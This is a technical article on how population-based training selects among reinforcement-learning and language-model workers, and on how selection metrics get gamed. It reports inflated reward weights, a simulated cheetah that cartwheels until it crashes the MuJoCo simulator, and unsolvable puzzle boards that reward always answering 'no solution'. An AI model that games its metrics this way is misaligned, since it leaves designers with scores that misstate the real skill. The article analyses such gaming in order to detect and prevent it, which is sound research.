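# Choosing the selection metric in population-based training of game and reinforcement-learning agents

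## How population-based training works and where the selection metric enters

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a program that plays a video game, by trial and error. The agent's policy is the rule that turns what it observes into an action. In modern systems the policy is a neural network, whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. After each action the environment sends back a number called the reward. The rewards from one episode, such as one game or one attempt at a maze, add up to the return. The learning algorithm changes the weights in small steps along a gradient, which is its estimate of the direction in which the return rises fastest.

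The training loop does not adjust some settings, called hyperparameters, such as the size of each step (the learning rate) and the strength of a bonus for trying varied actions. Results in reinforcement learning depend heavily on these settings, and a value that works early in training may work poorly later. In *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017) proposed tuning them during the run itself. Their method trains a population of agents, called workers, side by side, each with its own weights and hyperparameters. It periodically overwrites weak workers with altered copies of strong ones.

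Population-based training distinguishes weak agents from strong ones by comparing them on a number called the selection metric, which the user must choose.

### The algorithm

Every worker runs the same loop at its own pace, with no central process coordinating them. The details below come from the 2017 game experiments, which used 10 to 80 workers.

1. The worker trains for a while by ordinary gradient steps, under its current hyperparameters.
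2. It evaluates itself, which means computing the selection metric. In the games this was the average return of its last ten training episodes.
3. It checks whether it is ready for a change. Enough training must have passed since the last check for the hyperparameters to have had an effect, in this case one to ten million agent steps.
4. It compares itself with the rest. Under the rule called truncation selection, a worker in the bottom 20% picks a random worker from the top 20% and takes over that worker's weights and hyperparameters. Everyone else carries on unchanged.
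5. A worker that has just copied perturbs the hyperparameters it inherited, multiplying each by 0.8 or 1.2, or drawing a new value from the original range.
6. Training continues from the copied weights.

When the run ends, the algorithm returns the weights of the worker with the highest metric, so the same metric is used both to guide copying during training and to select the final agent. Whatever scores well on the metric can also spread through the entire population. Jaderberg and colleagues drew the family trees of two of their populations, and in both, every final worker descended from a single initial one.

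Later versions mostly adjust the cut-offs. *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* (Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues, 2025) replaces the bottom quarter of workers with copies from the top quarter and averages the metric over 512 evaluation episodes. The rule in *Population Based Training*, the documentation for Isaac Sim's robotics library, acts only on workers some distance below the population mean. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (Xu, Petrenko and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to language models, where evaluations are noisy, and overwrites a worker only if it trails the best by more than a set margin.

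### Two objectives in one run

Two different functions are at work in this loop. One is the function that the gradient steps push up between comparisons. The other is the selection metric. Borghi, Im and Pareschi (2026), in *Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics*, give the cleanest formal statement of the split. Worker i has weights θⁱ and hyperparameters hⁱ. Learning lowers a loss L(θ, h), and copying raises a fitness F(θ, h). In their model, the probability that a copying worker picks worker i is

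exp(F(θⁱ, hⁱ)) / Σⱼ exp(F(θʲ, hʲ)),

so a lead of 1 in fitness brings about 2.7 times as many copies. L does not appear in the formula at all. A worker with an excellent loss and a poor fitness leaves few descendants.

The practical advantage is that F need not be differentiable. A gradient step requires a function whose slope can be calculated, but comparing workers requires only a value for each one, such as matches won or tasks completed. Chen (2019), in *How evolutionary selection can train more capable self-driving cars*, describes a case at Waymo in which engineers wanted a network that found more than 99% of the pedestrians in a scene with as few false detections as possible. That goal is hard to write as a smooth loss, so the networks trained on simpler losses and competed on the real criterion every 15 minutes. This produced 24% fewer false detections than a hand-tuned network.

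Jaderberg and colleagues attach one condition, in a parenthesis, that the two functions "ought to be correlated", but they do not say how strongly. The condition matters because copying can only choose among behaviours that the gradient steps have already produced. If those steps never produce differences that matter for the metric, selection ranks agents by noise.

A small difference between the training reward and the selection metric can be useful. In one experiment by Xu and colleagues, a language model carries out errands in simulated phone apps, and automatic checks grade each attempt. An attempt that passes three of four checks earns a training reward of 0.75 but counts as a failure under the selection metric. Partial credit lets workers learn from incomplete attempts, and the strict metric keeps the population from filling up with workers that almost finish.

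### A worked example

The 2017 paper contains a toy problem small enough to follow by hand. Two numbers, θ₀ and θ₁, stand in for the network. The true objective is

Q(θ) = 1.2 − (θ₀² + θ₁²),

which peaks at 1.2 when both numbers are zero. The workers can read the value of Q but cannot take its gradient. What they can climb is a surrogate,

Q̂(θ | h) = 1.2 − (h₀θ₀² + h₁θ₁²),

where h₀ and h₁ are hyperparameters. There are two workers. Both start at θ = (0.9, 0.9), where Q is −0.42; one has h = (1, 0) and the other h = (0, 1).

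For the first worker, the surrogate reduces to 1.2 − θ₀². Its slope in θ₁ is zero, so θ₁ stays at 0.9 however long training lasts. As θ₀ shrinks to 0, the surrogate rises to its maximum of 1.2, but the true score Q reaches only 1.2 − 0.81 = 0.39, about a third of its maximum. The second worker ends with the same scores, with the coordinates swapped.

Now the worker with the lower Q copies the other's θ every four steps. With a step size of 0.05, each step multiplies the moving coordinate by 0.9. The table leaves out perturbation, and each worker keeps its own h.

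| Steps | θ of worker with h = (1, 0) | Q | θ of worker with h = (0, 1) | Q | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.90, 0.90) | −0.42 | (0.90, 0.90) | −0.42 | none |
| 4 | (0.59, 0.90) | 0.04 | (0.90, 0.59) | 0.04 | tie; let the second copy the first |
| 8 | (0.39, 0.90) | 0.24 | (0.59, 0.59) | 0.50 | the first copies the second |
| 12 | (0.39, 0.59) | 0.70 | (0.59, 0.39) | 0.70 | and so on towards 1.2 |

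By step 8 the second worker has passed the ceiling of 0.39. It copied a smaller θ₀, which its own training could never have produced, and then trained θ₁. In the paper's version, most of the gain also came from copying, and perturbation added a little. The split was less uneven on real tasks. On four levels of DeepMind Lab, a suite of 3D environments, copying both weights and hyperparameters did best on three, and copying weights alone did best on the fourth.

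Ray's *Visualizing Population Based Training (PBT) Hyperparameter Optimization*, a tutorial for an open-source library, reruns the example with slight changes and includes logs. In this version the weaker worker inherits h along with θ. Copying alone cannot help, because the inherited h still has a zero that keeps one coordinate of θ from changing, and multiplying that zero by 1.2 has no effect. The workers get past this by drawing new values of h at random. Without any copying, the two workers finish at 0.39 and 0.59, which differ because the tutorial gives θ₀² a weight of 3/4. With the full method, both reach about 1.2.

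All of this depends on selecting by Q. If the workers compared their surrogates instead, nothing would reveal a worker's frozen coordinate, because its surrogate leaves that coordinate out. And once h can change, a worker that draws h = (0, 0) would score the maximum of 1.2 whatever its θ. Its gradient would be zero, so it would never learn again, yet selection would favour it over every worker that could still improve.

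The example is simpler than real training in one respect, because Q can be measured directly. Ray's tutorial likens Q to true generalisation, which nobody can observe in practice, and then passes Q to the software as the metric. A real user has to supply a measurable substitute.

### What the original experiments selected on

| Domain | Selection metric | Reported result, random search or tuned baseline → population-based training |
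|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Lab | return of last ten training episodes | 93% → 106% of human score |
| Atari games | the same | 147% → 181% of human score |
| StarCraft II mini-games | the same | 36% → 39% of human score |
| English–German translation | BLEU on the 2012 news test set | BLEU 22.30 → 22.65 on the 2014 set |
| Image generation | Inception score from a small classifier | standard Inception score 6.45 → 6.89 |

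In the games, Jaderberg and colleagues trained workers on the game's reward and compared them using that same reward on the same levels, although the method allowed them to select on a different metric.

For translation, by contrast, the selection metric was BLEU, which measures how far the word sequences in a translation overlap with those in a human reference and usually cannot serve as a direct training objective. Selection used one year's news texts, monitoring used another's, and the reported result came from a third's. Using separate texts helps keep adaptation to the selection set from inflating the reported result, but it doesn't help if translations with high BLEU scores are not good translations.

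The image experiment is the one where the authors worried about the metric itself. The Inception score feeds generated images to a classifier and computes

exp( E[ KL( p(y|x) ‖ p(y) ) ] ),

where p(y|x) is the classifier's distribution over labels for one image, p(y) is the average of those distributions over all images, and KL measures how far apart the two are. The score is high when the classifier is confident about each picture and the labels vary from picture to picture. With the standard classifier's 1,000 labels, it runs from 1 to 1,000. Jaderberg and colleagues selected on a version computed with a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and reported the standard version, in order "to avoid directly optimising the final performance metric". The precaution made a visible difference to the figures: the best standard score that any worker reached at any time was 7.02,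 against the 6.89 they reported.

A second classifier helps against the quirks of the first but does little about flaws in the Inception Score's formula, which both versions share. A generator that had memorised its training pictures would probably do well on either. In *A Note on the Inception Score*, Barratt and Sharma (2018) adjusted the pixels of a generator's output along the classifier's gradient until the score reached 900, though the pictures looked no more natural than before. *On the Robustness of Quality Measures for GANs* (2022) shows random noise scoring over 135 and real-looking images scoring below 3. Both attacks change pixels directly, which puts far more pressure on the score than choosing between learning rates does, and a gain of 0.44 points is no sign of a similar effect. Barratt and Sharma argue that using the score to choose between models also tends to raise it without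 improving the pictures, but they did not measure how fast this happens.

### Intended skill, gaming and the choice of metric

The intended skill is the ability the designer wants, such as playing well against any opponent or producing translations that a reader would accept. Every selection metric measures it imperfectly. Gaming the metric means raising it without improving the intended skill, or while making that skill worse. The term doesn't imply that the worker intends this, since learning and copying amplify whatever scores well.

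Xu and colleagues found an exploitable flaw in a set of logic puzzles. Two sign errors in the program that generated sliding-tile boards had let through 3,070 unsolvable boards out of 6,024, so a model that always answered "no solution" would have earned about half the marks for that puzzle. The researchers replaced the boards. Testing on new boards from the same faulty program would not have exposed the problem, because always answering "no solution" would have scored just as well on them.

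A run can also go wrong without any gaming, because the metric describes a worker only at the moment of comparison. Dalibard and Jaderberg (2021), in *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training*, selected image classifiers on their current validation accuracy, which was a good measure of the skill in question. Lowering the learning rate gives an immediate boost in accuracy, so selection led to lowering it far too early. The resulting schedule reached a test accuracy of 71.7%, compared with 76.6% for a hand-tuned one. Ranking some workers by their rate of improvement instead raised the result to 76.5%. Doulazmi and colleagues link the same weakness to how often workers are compared. Frequent comparisons reward quick gains, while very rare ones make the method close to random search.

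The metrics in use fall into three families. The training reward takes the least extra work to obtain, because each worker's reinforcement learning already maximises it between selections. It is often a shaped reward, with extra terms, such as speed towards the ball, that make learning easier. Each term has a multiplier, called its reward weight, which may differ between workers and mutate like any other hyperparameter.

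The task outcome, such as a match won, a goal reached or a distance travelled, measures success directly. Isaac Sim's example configuration for a robot hand that turns a cube ranks workers by consecutive successes rather than reward. In competitive games the outcome depends on the opponent, and designers often condense wins and losses into an Elo rating, a single number for each agent, fitted so that the difference between two agents' ratings predicts how likely each is to win. A single number per agent describes results poorly when they are non-transitive, meaning that A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C, and C tends to beat A.

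Held-out evaluation uses tasks, maps, random seeds or opponents that the workers do not train on. It includes cross-play, in which agents that did not train together play as opponents or partners. The families overlap, since a designer can count wins on unfamiliar maps. But material that guides copying is no longer held out, even if no gradient step used it, because the population has adapted to it through selection. The Waymo engineers and Xu and colleagues each kept a further set of examples out of both learning and copying, and measured their final results on it.

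## Selecting on training reward

Training reward is a sound selection metric when all workers share one fixed reward that measures the task. In most Atari games, for example, the reward is the change in the game's score. If the goal is to score highly, the worker with the higher average return is the better player, regardless of its learning rate.

This holds even when workers learn from different signals. In their Atari experiments, Jaderberg and colleagues trained Feudal Networks, in which one part of the network sets goals for another and gives it an extra, internal reward for pursuing them. Population-based training tuned the weight on that internal reward, so each worker learned from its own mixture of internal and game reward, but it ranked workers only by the game reward. On Ms. Pac-Man, population-based training scored 9,001, compared with 6,506 for random search.

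Shahid, Narang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Population-Based Reinforcement Learning across Robotic Tasks with GPU-Accelerated Simulation*, ranked populations of 4, 8 or 16 workers by average return on four simulated robot tasks. The hyperparameters they tuned, such as the bonus for varied actions, did not change the reward function. With PPO, a standard learning algorithm, the populations earned higher returns than single agents on three tasks and about the same on the fourth, picking up a nut. The researchers also tested nut-picking on a real robot arm without further training. This test is a useful check on the simulated reward, but it is weaker evidence about the selection because the PPO populations had brought no gain on that task.

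### Workers with different reward weights

Reward weights affect learning as much as the learning rate does, so designers often let population-based training tune them too. The simulated footballers in *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football* (2021) each maximise

J = E[ Σₗ αₗ Σₜ γₗᵗ rₗ(t) ],

where rₗ(t) is the l-th reward term at time t, αₗ is its weight and γₗ is its discount factor, a number below 1 that shrinks rewards lying further in the future. The outer loop of the training sets both α and γ for each player. Two players with different settings are therefore maximising two different functions, and the larger value of J need not belong to the better footballer.

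Selecting on training reward can go badly, as a small example shows. Two workers play a game with at most one goal per episode. Both get 10 points per goal. Worker A also gets 0.1 points per unit of speed towards the ball, and worker B gets 0.5.

| | Worker A | Worker B |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes with a goal | 60% | 30% |
| Units of speed per episode | 20 | 30 |
| Return under its own weights | 10 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 20 = 8 | 10 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 30 = 18 |
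| Return under A's weights | 8 | 6 |
| Return under B's weights | 16 | 18 |

If each worker reports its return under its own reward weights, B wins 18 to 8 and replaces A, although A scores twice as often. Twelve of B's 18 points come from its larger weight on speed. Scoring both workers with A's weights removes those 12 points, and A wins 8 to 6.

Scoring both agents with the same reward weights makes their totals comparable, but the weights still have to be sensible. If a goal is worth 10 points, B ranks above A whenever the common speed weight exceeds 0.3, as the last row of the table shows. A designer who chooses such a weight has in effect decided that running about is worth more than scoring. Ranking by goal rate avoids having to weigh speed against goals, and it picks A.

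The damage grows over a run because copying passes on the reward weights too. Suppose two workers inherit B's policy, and perturbation multiplies one's speed weight by 1.2 and the other's by 0.8. Before any further learning, the first has a return of 21 and the second has 15. The first is therefore more likely to be copied, and perturbation will raise the weight again in some of the copies. Ten such increases multiply a weight by 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2. B's speed weight would rise from 0.5 to about 3.1, and the same 30 units of speed would add 93 points to the return instead of 15.

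When reward weights climb steadily across a population selected on its own returns, the first explanation to check is that selection favors larger weights because they inflate those returns. Chance alone would not produce a steady climb, because five increases by a factor of 1.2 and five decreases by a factor of 0.8 leave a weight at about 0.82 of its starting value.

The policy then adapts to the weights. Under A's original weights, a goal is worth 100 units of speed. At a speed weight of 3.1, it is worth about three, so the gradient steps train the worker to run and largely ignore the goal. Penalty weights shrink instead, because lowering them raises a worker's return. Ten successive cuts of 20% leave a penalty, such as one for falling over, at about a tenth of its original weight.

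Bounding or rescaling the weights only partly solves the problem. A designer can bound each weight, as Xu and colleagues do for all the numeric hyperparameters in their language-model runs. This limits the inflation, but where selection favours larger weights, it will still push the population towards the upper bound. A designer can also rescale each worker's weights to sum to one. The return is then a weighted average of goals and units of speed, and because 30 units of speed is a larger number than 0.6 goals, a worker that puts all its weight on speed gets the highest average.

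Freezing the overall size of the reward has a cost of its own. Dierkes, Hoos and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape*, write the shaped reward as

r̃ = α · (r + f^w),

where r is the original reward, f^w is the sum of the shaping terms with weights w, and α scales the whole. Doubling α doubles every return without changing what the worker does. Yet α is a genuine hyperparameter for Soft Actor-Critic, a learning algorithm that trades reward against randomness in its actions, and Dierkes and colleagues tuned it on two walking tasks. They could do so safely because they compared configurations on a separate task objective, such as the distance walked, which the learning algorithm never saw. *Evolving Rewards to Automate Reinforcement Learning* (2019) likewise describes a search over shaped rewards that uses a separate objective as the judge.

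Discount factors cause the same problem if workers report discounted returns. A reward of 1 per step adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 for γ = 0.99 and 1,000 for γ = 0.999. Adding up the raw rewards avoids this if the episodes have the same length limit.

Real training runs show that total reward can be a poor measure of behaviour. *Training Large Language Models for Small-Molecule Design with Synthetic Task Scaling* (2026) reports on a language model trained under three different weightings of two rewards, one for how well a designed molecule binds to its target and one for meeting constraints. Both rewards reached similar values in all three runs and only their weighted sums differed, so ranking the runs by total would mostly have ranked the weightings. A separate evaluation found a noticeable difference between the resulting models that was barely visible in the two reward curves. These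 were separate runs and not a population, but ranking a population by weighted total would have the same problem.

Even when the same formula is applied to every worker, the results may not be comparable if each worker supplies its own test data. In *On the Importance of Hyperparameter Optimization for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Rajan and colleagues (2021) trained a simulated cheetah with PETS, an algorithm in which neural networks learn to predict what the body will do next and a planner searches those predictions for good actions. The gradient steps reduce prediction error, so a designer might consider selecting on it too.

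Selecting workers by how well their models predicted their own recent trials would have picked the wrong ones. In a test with 40 models, the five with the lowest returns made better predictions by this measure than the five with the highest returns. The low-return models' cheetahs kept falling to the ground, and the networks had overfitted to that narrow experience. When Zhang and colleagues tested the networks on more successful trials collected by other policies, the high-return models predicted better.

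### A shared reward and a broken simulator

In their main experiments, Zhang and colleagues selected workers by return, averaged over each worker's last three trials. All workers were rewarded for forward speed, which matched the stated task of running to the right as fast as possible. Since the reward was the same for every worker, differences in reward weights could not distort the selection.

The task was HalfCheetah, a standard benchmark in the MuJoCo physics simulator. The population had 40 workers, each trained for 300 trials of 1,000 steps. Truncation selection ran every five trials with the usual 20% cut-offs. Three quarters of the copies then perturbed their hyperparameters, and the rest drew new values. The hyperparameters controlled how the prediction networks trained in one experiment and the planner in another.

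When the search tuned the training hyperparameters, the five best workers reached a return of around 50,000. Most of the workers that learned an ordinary running gait in the planner experiment, under other search methods, finished around 10,000. Lambert, Zhang and colleagues (2021) explain in *The importance of hyperparameter optimization for model-based reinforcement learning* that the high scorers had stopped running and learned to turn a stumble into a cartwheel, because chained cartwheels build up far more speed than running does. Some went so fast that the simulator failed with a numerical overflow. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a bug that lets the forward speed go to infinity, and they stopped plotting a population's curve once the error had halted a third of its members.

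The cartwheel games the metric if the designer wanted a running robot, but it is a fair solution if the designer wanted speed by any means, as long as the simulated physics remains plausible. The overflow games the metric in either case, since no reading of the task includes making the simulator fail. It is also hard to say how much of the 50,000 a real robot could earn, because the score does not separate reward earned under plausible physics from the rest.

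Copying helped the behaviour to spread. Zhang and colleagues credit a few workers that learned the rolling gait with most of the lead in the planner experiment. When they copied only a worker's weights and hyperparameters, without the experience behind them, the average return of the top five fell by 75% in the experiment on training hyperparameters and by 25% in the planner experiment. However, when they started fresh runs with the best settings from each search, those from random search and from Hyperband, which tries many settings briefly and continues with the promising ones, did better on this task than the schedules from population-based training. The pressure towards such behaviour comes from searching hard for a high return, whether or not the search uses copying.

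One variant avoided the cartwheels by accident. It kept an archive of the best workers so far and periodically used them to replace poor performers. In the planner experiment, its whole population learned to run fast and none learned to roll. A cheetah has to stumble before it can cartwheel, and stumbling earns less reward than running, so the variant kept replacing stumbling workers before they learned to cartwheel. It would also replace a worker that was learning a legitimate skill if the worker's performance had to drop first.

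Replacing the reward with a task outcome would not have fixed this, because the cartwheeling cheetah also covers the most distance. Testing with new random seeds in the same simulator would give it the same advantage. Detecting the problem requires a check other than the score, such as a video, a limit on plausible speeds or a second simulator. Lambert and colleagues argue more broadly that researchers had come to treat MuJoCo scores as a stand-in for real-world performance, which left progress open to gaming.

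### Reward now and reward later

Even a reward that is the same for all workers, has no exploits and measures the task perfectly can mislead selection, because selection compares workers during the run, while the designer cares about performance at the end. This caused the premature learning-rate cuts in Dalibard and Jaderberg's image classifiers.

A high learning rate keeps the weights moving around a good solution. Lowering the rate lets them settle, which quickly improves performance but slows later progress towards anything better. A worker that lowers its rate early wins the next comparison and passes the low rate to its copies, which replace workers that kept a high rate and might have overtaken it. After a few rounds, the population may have no high-rate workers left to show that lowering the rate early was a mistake.

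Doulazmi and colleagues call this hyperparameter collapse and find the same tendency in the bonus for varied actions. Reducing that bonus means fewer wasted moves now but also fewer discoveries later. In one of their runs, a simulated humanoid stopped improving after 340 million of 3 billion steps. A typical trap in this task is running on one leg, which earns a decent return and is hard to unlearn because almost any change ends in a fall. Bai and Cheng (2024), in *Generalized Population-Based Training for Hyperparameter Optimization in Reinforcement Learning*, call the workers lost in this way "late bloomers". Their method compares workers in random pairs and nudges the loser's hyperparameters in a promising direction. This spreads the copying more widely but still judges each worker on its current return.

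A related error arises when workers train at different speeds, because comparing their latest versions favours whichever worker has used the most computation. Xu and colleagues therefore compare each of their eight language models with the versions the others had reached after the same running time. A model that copies another keeps its own running time instead of taking on that of the model it copied.

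### Selecting on the rate of improvement

Dalibard and Jaderberg's FIRE PBT is meant to predict which workers will do well later. It splits the population into a chain of groups. The last group selects on current performance, as in standard PBT. Every other group selects on how quickly its weights improve when trained with the next group's hyperparameters.

That quantity requires an experiment, so the method sets some workers aside as evaluators. Each evaluator repeats four steps:

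1. It copies the weights of the worker that has waited longest for an evaluation.
2. It copies the hyperparameters of the best worker in the next group.
3. It trains with this combination and records how performance changes.
4. If its curve is convincingly better than that of the worker whose hyperparameters it borrowed, that worker takes over the evaluator's weights.

Suppose the first group uses a high learning rate and the second a low one. A worker in the first group may perform poorly at first, but if its weights improve quickly once an evaluator trains them at the low rate, it scores well in its own group and the improved weights move to the second group. The best network will then have trained at a high rate first and a low rate afterwards, the schedule that ordinary selection tends to eliminate.

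Networks usually improve fastest while they are still bad, so FIRE PBT lines up two curves at the point where they show the same performance before comparing their rates of improvement. Suppose one evaluator starts at 50% accuracy and reaches 60% after 400 steps, while another starts at 60%. The method compares the first curve from step 400 with the second from its start, over the same number of steps. If the first then peaks at 64% and the second at 66%, the difference is two points in the second's favor. A worker's fitness is the sum of these differences over all the workers in its group that have a curve.

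In the ImageNet image-classification test, which varied only the learning rate, this brought the result close to that of the hand-tuned schedule. Dalibard and Jaderberg ran each method five times with 50 workers, then trained a new network with the best schedule found. With only 22 workers, FIRE PBT's schedules reached 76.0% test accuracy, over four points higher than those of ordinary population-based training with 50, so having more than twice as many workers did not make up for the weaker metric.

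In the random search baseline on ImageNet, all 50 workers used a hand-tuned schedule with the same shape, and only its overall scale was random. FIRE PBT therefore matched the hand-tuned schedule without being given its shape, but did not improve on it.

For reinforcement learning, Dalibard and Jaderberg used two walking tasks, Ant and Humanoid, with two groups of 18 workers and 14 evaluators. They ran each method three times, for 6 billion steps per worker. FIRE PBT learned faster and ended with higher returns than ordinary population-based training and random search, though the paper gives these results only as curves. The workers' own returns are the right evidence here, because reusing a schedule in a new run works less well than it does on ImageNet. *Iterated Population Based Training with Task-Agnostic Restarts* (2025) reports that replaying a discovered schedule works about as well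 as the original run in image classification but noticeably less well in reinforcement learning.

The method assumes that, of two networks with similar performance and hyperparameters, the one improving faster will end up better. Where two curves never overlap, it also assumes that progress slows steadily over time. Doulazmi and colleagues consider the first assumption quite strong. Both look reasonable for image classifiers, which learn smoothly, but less so for a walking robot, which may stay on a plateau for a long time and then discover a new gait. The stumbling cheetahs would have looked unpromising under either assumption.

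### Comparing workers at several frequencies

Doulazmi and colleagues argue that the best proxy for long-term performance is "long-term performance itself". Their method, Multiple-Frequencies PBT, keeps the ordinary return as its metric but changes how long workers train before it compares them. It divides 32 workers into four groups of eight and runs selection in them every 1, 10, 25 and 50 million steps, respectively.

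Within a group, the bottom quarter copies the top quarter as usual. Workers in the third quarter can be replaced by better ones from other groups. When a worker from a slower group beats one in a faster group, the faster group has probably been greedy, so it copies both the weights and the hyperparameters. When a worker from a faster group beats one in a slower group, the slower group copies only the weights and combines them with the hyperparameters of its own best worker. This prevents a learning rate that was cut too early from spreading into the slower groups. Results were worse in a test where hyperparameters were always copied with the weights.

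The researchers compared the methods on five walking and running tasks in Brax, a physics simulator, tuning the learning rate and the bonus for varied actions. Random search used the same number of workers but never copied or changed anything. The table gives the return of the best worker, averaged over the middle half of seven runs.

| Task | Random search, 50 million steps | Ordinary PBT, 50 million | Multiple-Frequencies PBT, 50 million | Random search, 1 billion steps | Ordinary PBT, 1 billion | Multiple-Frequencies PBT, 1 billion |
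|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 9,021 | 8,348 | 9,266 | 17,713 | 16,171 | 23,793 |
| Hopper | 2,437 | 2,542 | 2,579 | 2,498 | 2,519 | 2,819 |
| Ant | 6,858 | 6,820 | 7,115 | 9,050 | 7,900 | 9,654 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,906 | 4,914 | 5,154 | 5,503 | 5,143 | 5,837 |
| Walker2D | 3,309 | 3,822 | 3,852 | 7,005 | 3,870 | 9,545 |

After 50 million steps, ordinary population-based training matches or beats random search on every task except Humanoid. After a billion, it trails on four of the five tasks. The change is starkest on Walker2D, where its return grew by only 48 points over the last 950 million steps while random search's return more than doubled. A researcher who stopped at 50 million steps would have concluded that selection on current return was working well. Multiple-Frequencies PBT leads on all five tasks at both points, and at a billion steps its margin over random search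 ranges from 6% on HalfCheetah to 36% on Walker2D.

Doulazmi and colleagues tested how much of the damage came from the hyperparameters by repeating the comparison with every worker fixed at the default settings, so that selection could copy only weights. On HalfCheetah and Walker2D, ordinary population-based training then beat a set of workers that never copied each other, and its performance dropped when tuning was switched back on. Discarding hyperparameter settings early is therefore a plausible cause of the damage on these two tasks. On other tasks, population-based training could fall behind even without tuning, because repeated copying had left the population with too few different policies to continue from.

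All these scores measure return on the reward that the workers trained on. Waiting longer between comparisons finds policies that earn more of that reward in the long run, which helps only to the extent that the reward measures the skill. It could even make an exploit easier to reach, because in a group that waits 50 million steps between comparisons, a simulated cheetah that stumbles at first has time to learn to cartwheel.

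No experiment directly compares FIRE PBT with Multiple-Frequencies PBT. Doulazmi and colleagues left out FIRE PBT because it has no public code, its paper omits details of the curve smoothing, and its ImageNet experiment took 200 days of computing on specialised chips. They did test a much simpler remedy, ordinary population-based training with less frequent comparisons between workers. Most of these versions beat random search. The best interval between comparisons varied by task, at 50 million steps for Humanoid and 25 million for HalfCheetah, and a designer would not know it in advance. Multiple-Frequencies PBT matched or beat every single-interval version by the end of training, and on most tasks it reached their performance in fewer steps.

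## Selecting on the task outcome while training on a shaped reward

In the ball-game example, ranking workers by goal rate identified the better player without anyone having to decide how many points a unit of speed is worth. A training run can keep selection separate from the shaped reward throughout. Each worker uses its own reward weights and learns from a dense shaped reward, which gives feedback at almost every step, but selection depends only on whether, or how well, the worker did the task. A set of reward weights then spreads only if agents that train on it do the task well.

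### Rewards chosen for their results

The design assumes that the best reward to learn from may differ from what the designer wants. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, gave this idea a definition, using evolution as their model. Animals enjoy eating, playing and exploring, although evolution "scores" only reproduction. In the same way, a designer can fix a fitness function F and search for the reward function r that produces the fittest learner:

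r* = arg maxᵣ E[ F(h) ],

where h is the whole history of an agent that learns from r in an environment drawn from some set. In a population, r corresponds to the training reward and F to the selection metric.

Singh and colleagues' first experiment puts an agent in a 6 × 6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. Fitness rises by one for each time step on which the agent is not hungry. Drinking adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent cannot eat. They tried 3,240 reward functions, each assigning a value to every combination of hunger and thirst, over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. Every reward function that beat the best purely hunger-based one also penalised thirst. Fitness peaked when the reward for being both hungry and thirsty was 0.04 per step lower than the reward for being only hungry. Some other reward functions made quenching thirst so attractive that the agent rarely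 ate.

A year later, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues added a foraging task with a much larger gap. The agent hunts for worms that it can detect only when standing on the same square, and it plans with a model that wrongly assumes it can observe everything relevant. An agent rewarded only for eating had an average lifetime fitness of 1.09, because it kept expecting food where it had found food before and got stuck. Random movement achieved 60.5. The best reward function, which put most of its weight on actions the agent had not tried recently, achieved 408.7.

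If the search includes the fitness-based reward among its candidates, the best candidate can never have lower expected fitness than that reward. This guarantee applies only to F and assumes that the search measures F accurately. The two grid experiments nearly met that condition because the researchers could test the candidates almost exhaustively over many simulated lifetimes. *Strong Mitigation* (Bratman, Singh and colleagues) describes the benefit as compensation for an agent's limited computing resources, which suggests that the best reward depends on the agent.

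### Shaping that leaves the optimum alone

An older approach tries to make the shaped reward safe in itself. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied extra terms of the form

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where s and s′ are the states before and after an action, γ is the discount factor, and Φ, the potential, is any function that assigns a number to each state, such as minus the distance to the goal. Adding such a term does not change which policies are optimal. The reason is that the terms cancel along a path. Each state's potential enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so after discounting only the first and last states contribute. If the final potential is zero, the total is −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state, and no action can affect it.

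The cancellation removes a common flaw in hand-written rewards. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, recounts how an agent learned to ride a simulated bicycle in circles because its designers had rewarded progress towards the goal without penalising movement away from it. With a potential-based reward, the penalties in each loop would have equalled the rewards.

Singh and colleagues point out that this safety limits what shaping can do. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that potential-based shaping has the same effect on several learning algorithms as starting them with different value estimates, so its influence fades as learning corrects those estimates. It can speed up an agent that would eventually have found the optimum anyway, but it does not help the worm-hunter, whose planning goes wrong for its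 whole life and which needs a lasting incentive to explore. The speed-up can also be small. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* reports only marginally faster learning on a humanoid robot, though the potential-based terms were much less sensitive to their scaling and therefore easier to tune.

Potential-based shaping also does not make the returns of different workers comparable. Suppose the potential is minus w times the distance to the goal, discounting is negligible, and two workers each start 10 metres away and walk straight to the goal. Shaping adds 10w to each worker's return, so a worker with w = 5 gets 50 points and a worker with w = 1 gets 10 for the same walk. A population that mutates w and selects on shaped return will still favour large values of w, so it needs a separate selection metric.

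### Searching for reward weights in navigation

*Learning Navigation Behaviors End-to-End with AutoRL* (Chiang, Faust and colleagues, 2018) applies the design to a wheeled robot that steers by laser range readings. In one task the robot drives to a goal, and the outcome is whether it arrives. The shaped reward for this task has six terms: a penalty per step, distance to the goal, collisions, turning, clearance from obstacles and arrival. In the other task the robot follows a path, and the outcome is the fraction of waypoints reached.

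The search trained 1,000 agents per task, 100 at a time, and chose each new set of reward weights based on earlier results. After training, it scored each agent on the outcome alone. The best path-follower reached 56% of waypoints, compared with 26% for a hand-tuned reward, and the best goal-seeker scored 0.90, compared with 0.54. A second search then fixed the winning reward and chose the network's layer sizes by return, which was sound because all the candidates now shared one reward.

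The gains shrank in three larger buildings that the agents had not trained in, where Chiang and colleagues also allowed more time per trip. Path-following succeeded 98.7% of the time, compared with 88.3% for the hand-tuned version, but driving to a goal succeeded only 89% of the time, compared with 86.5%. The hand-tuned robots tended to twirl, alternating between forward and reverse, which lengthened their trips. This would have put them at a greater disadvantage under the time limit used in training than under the longer one.

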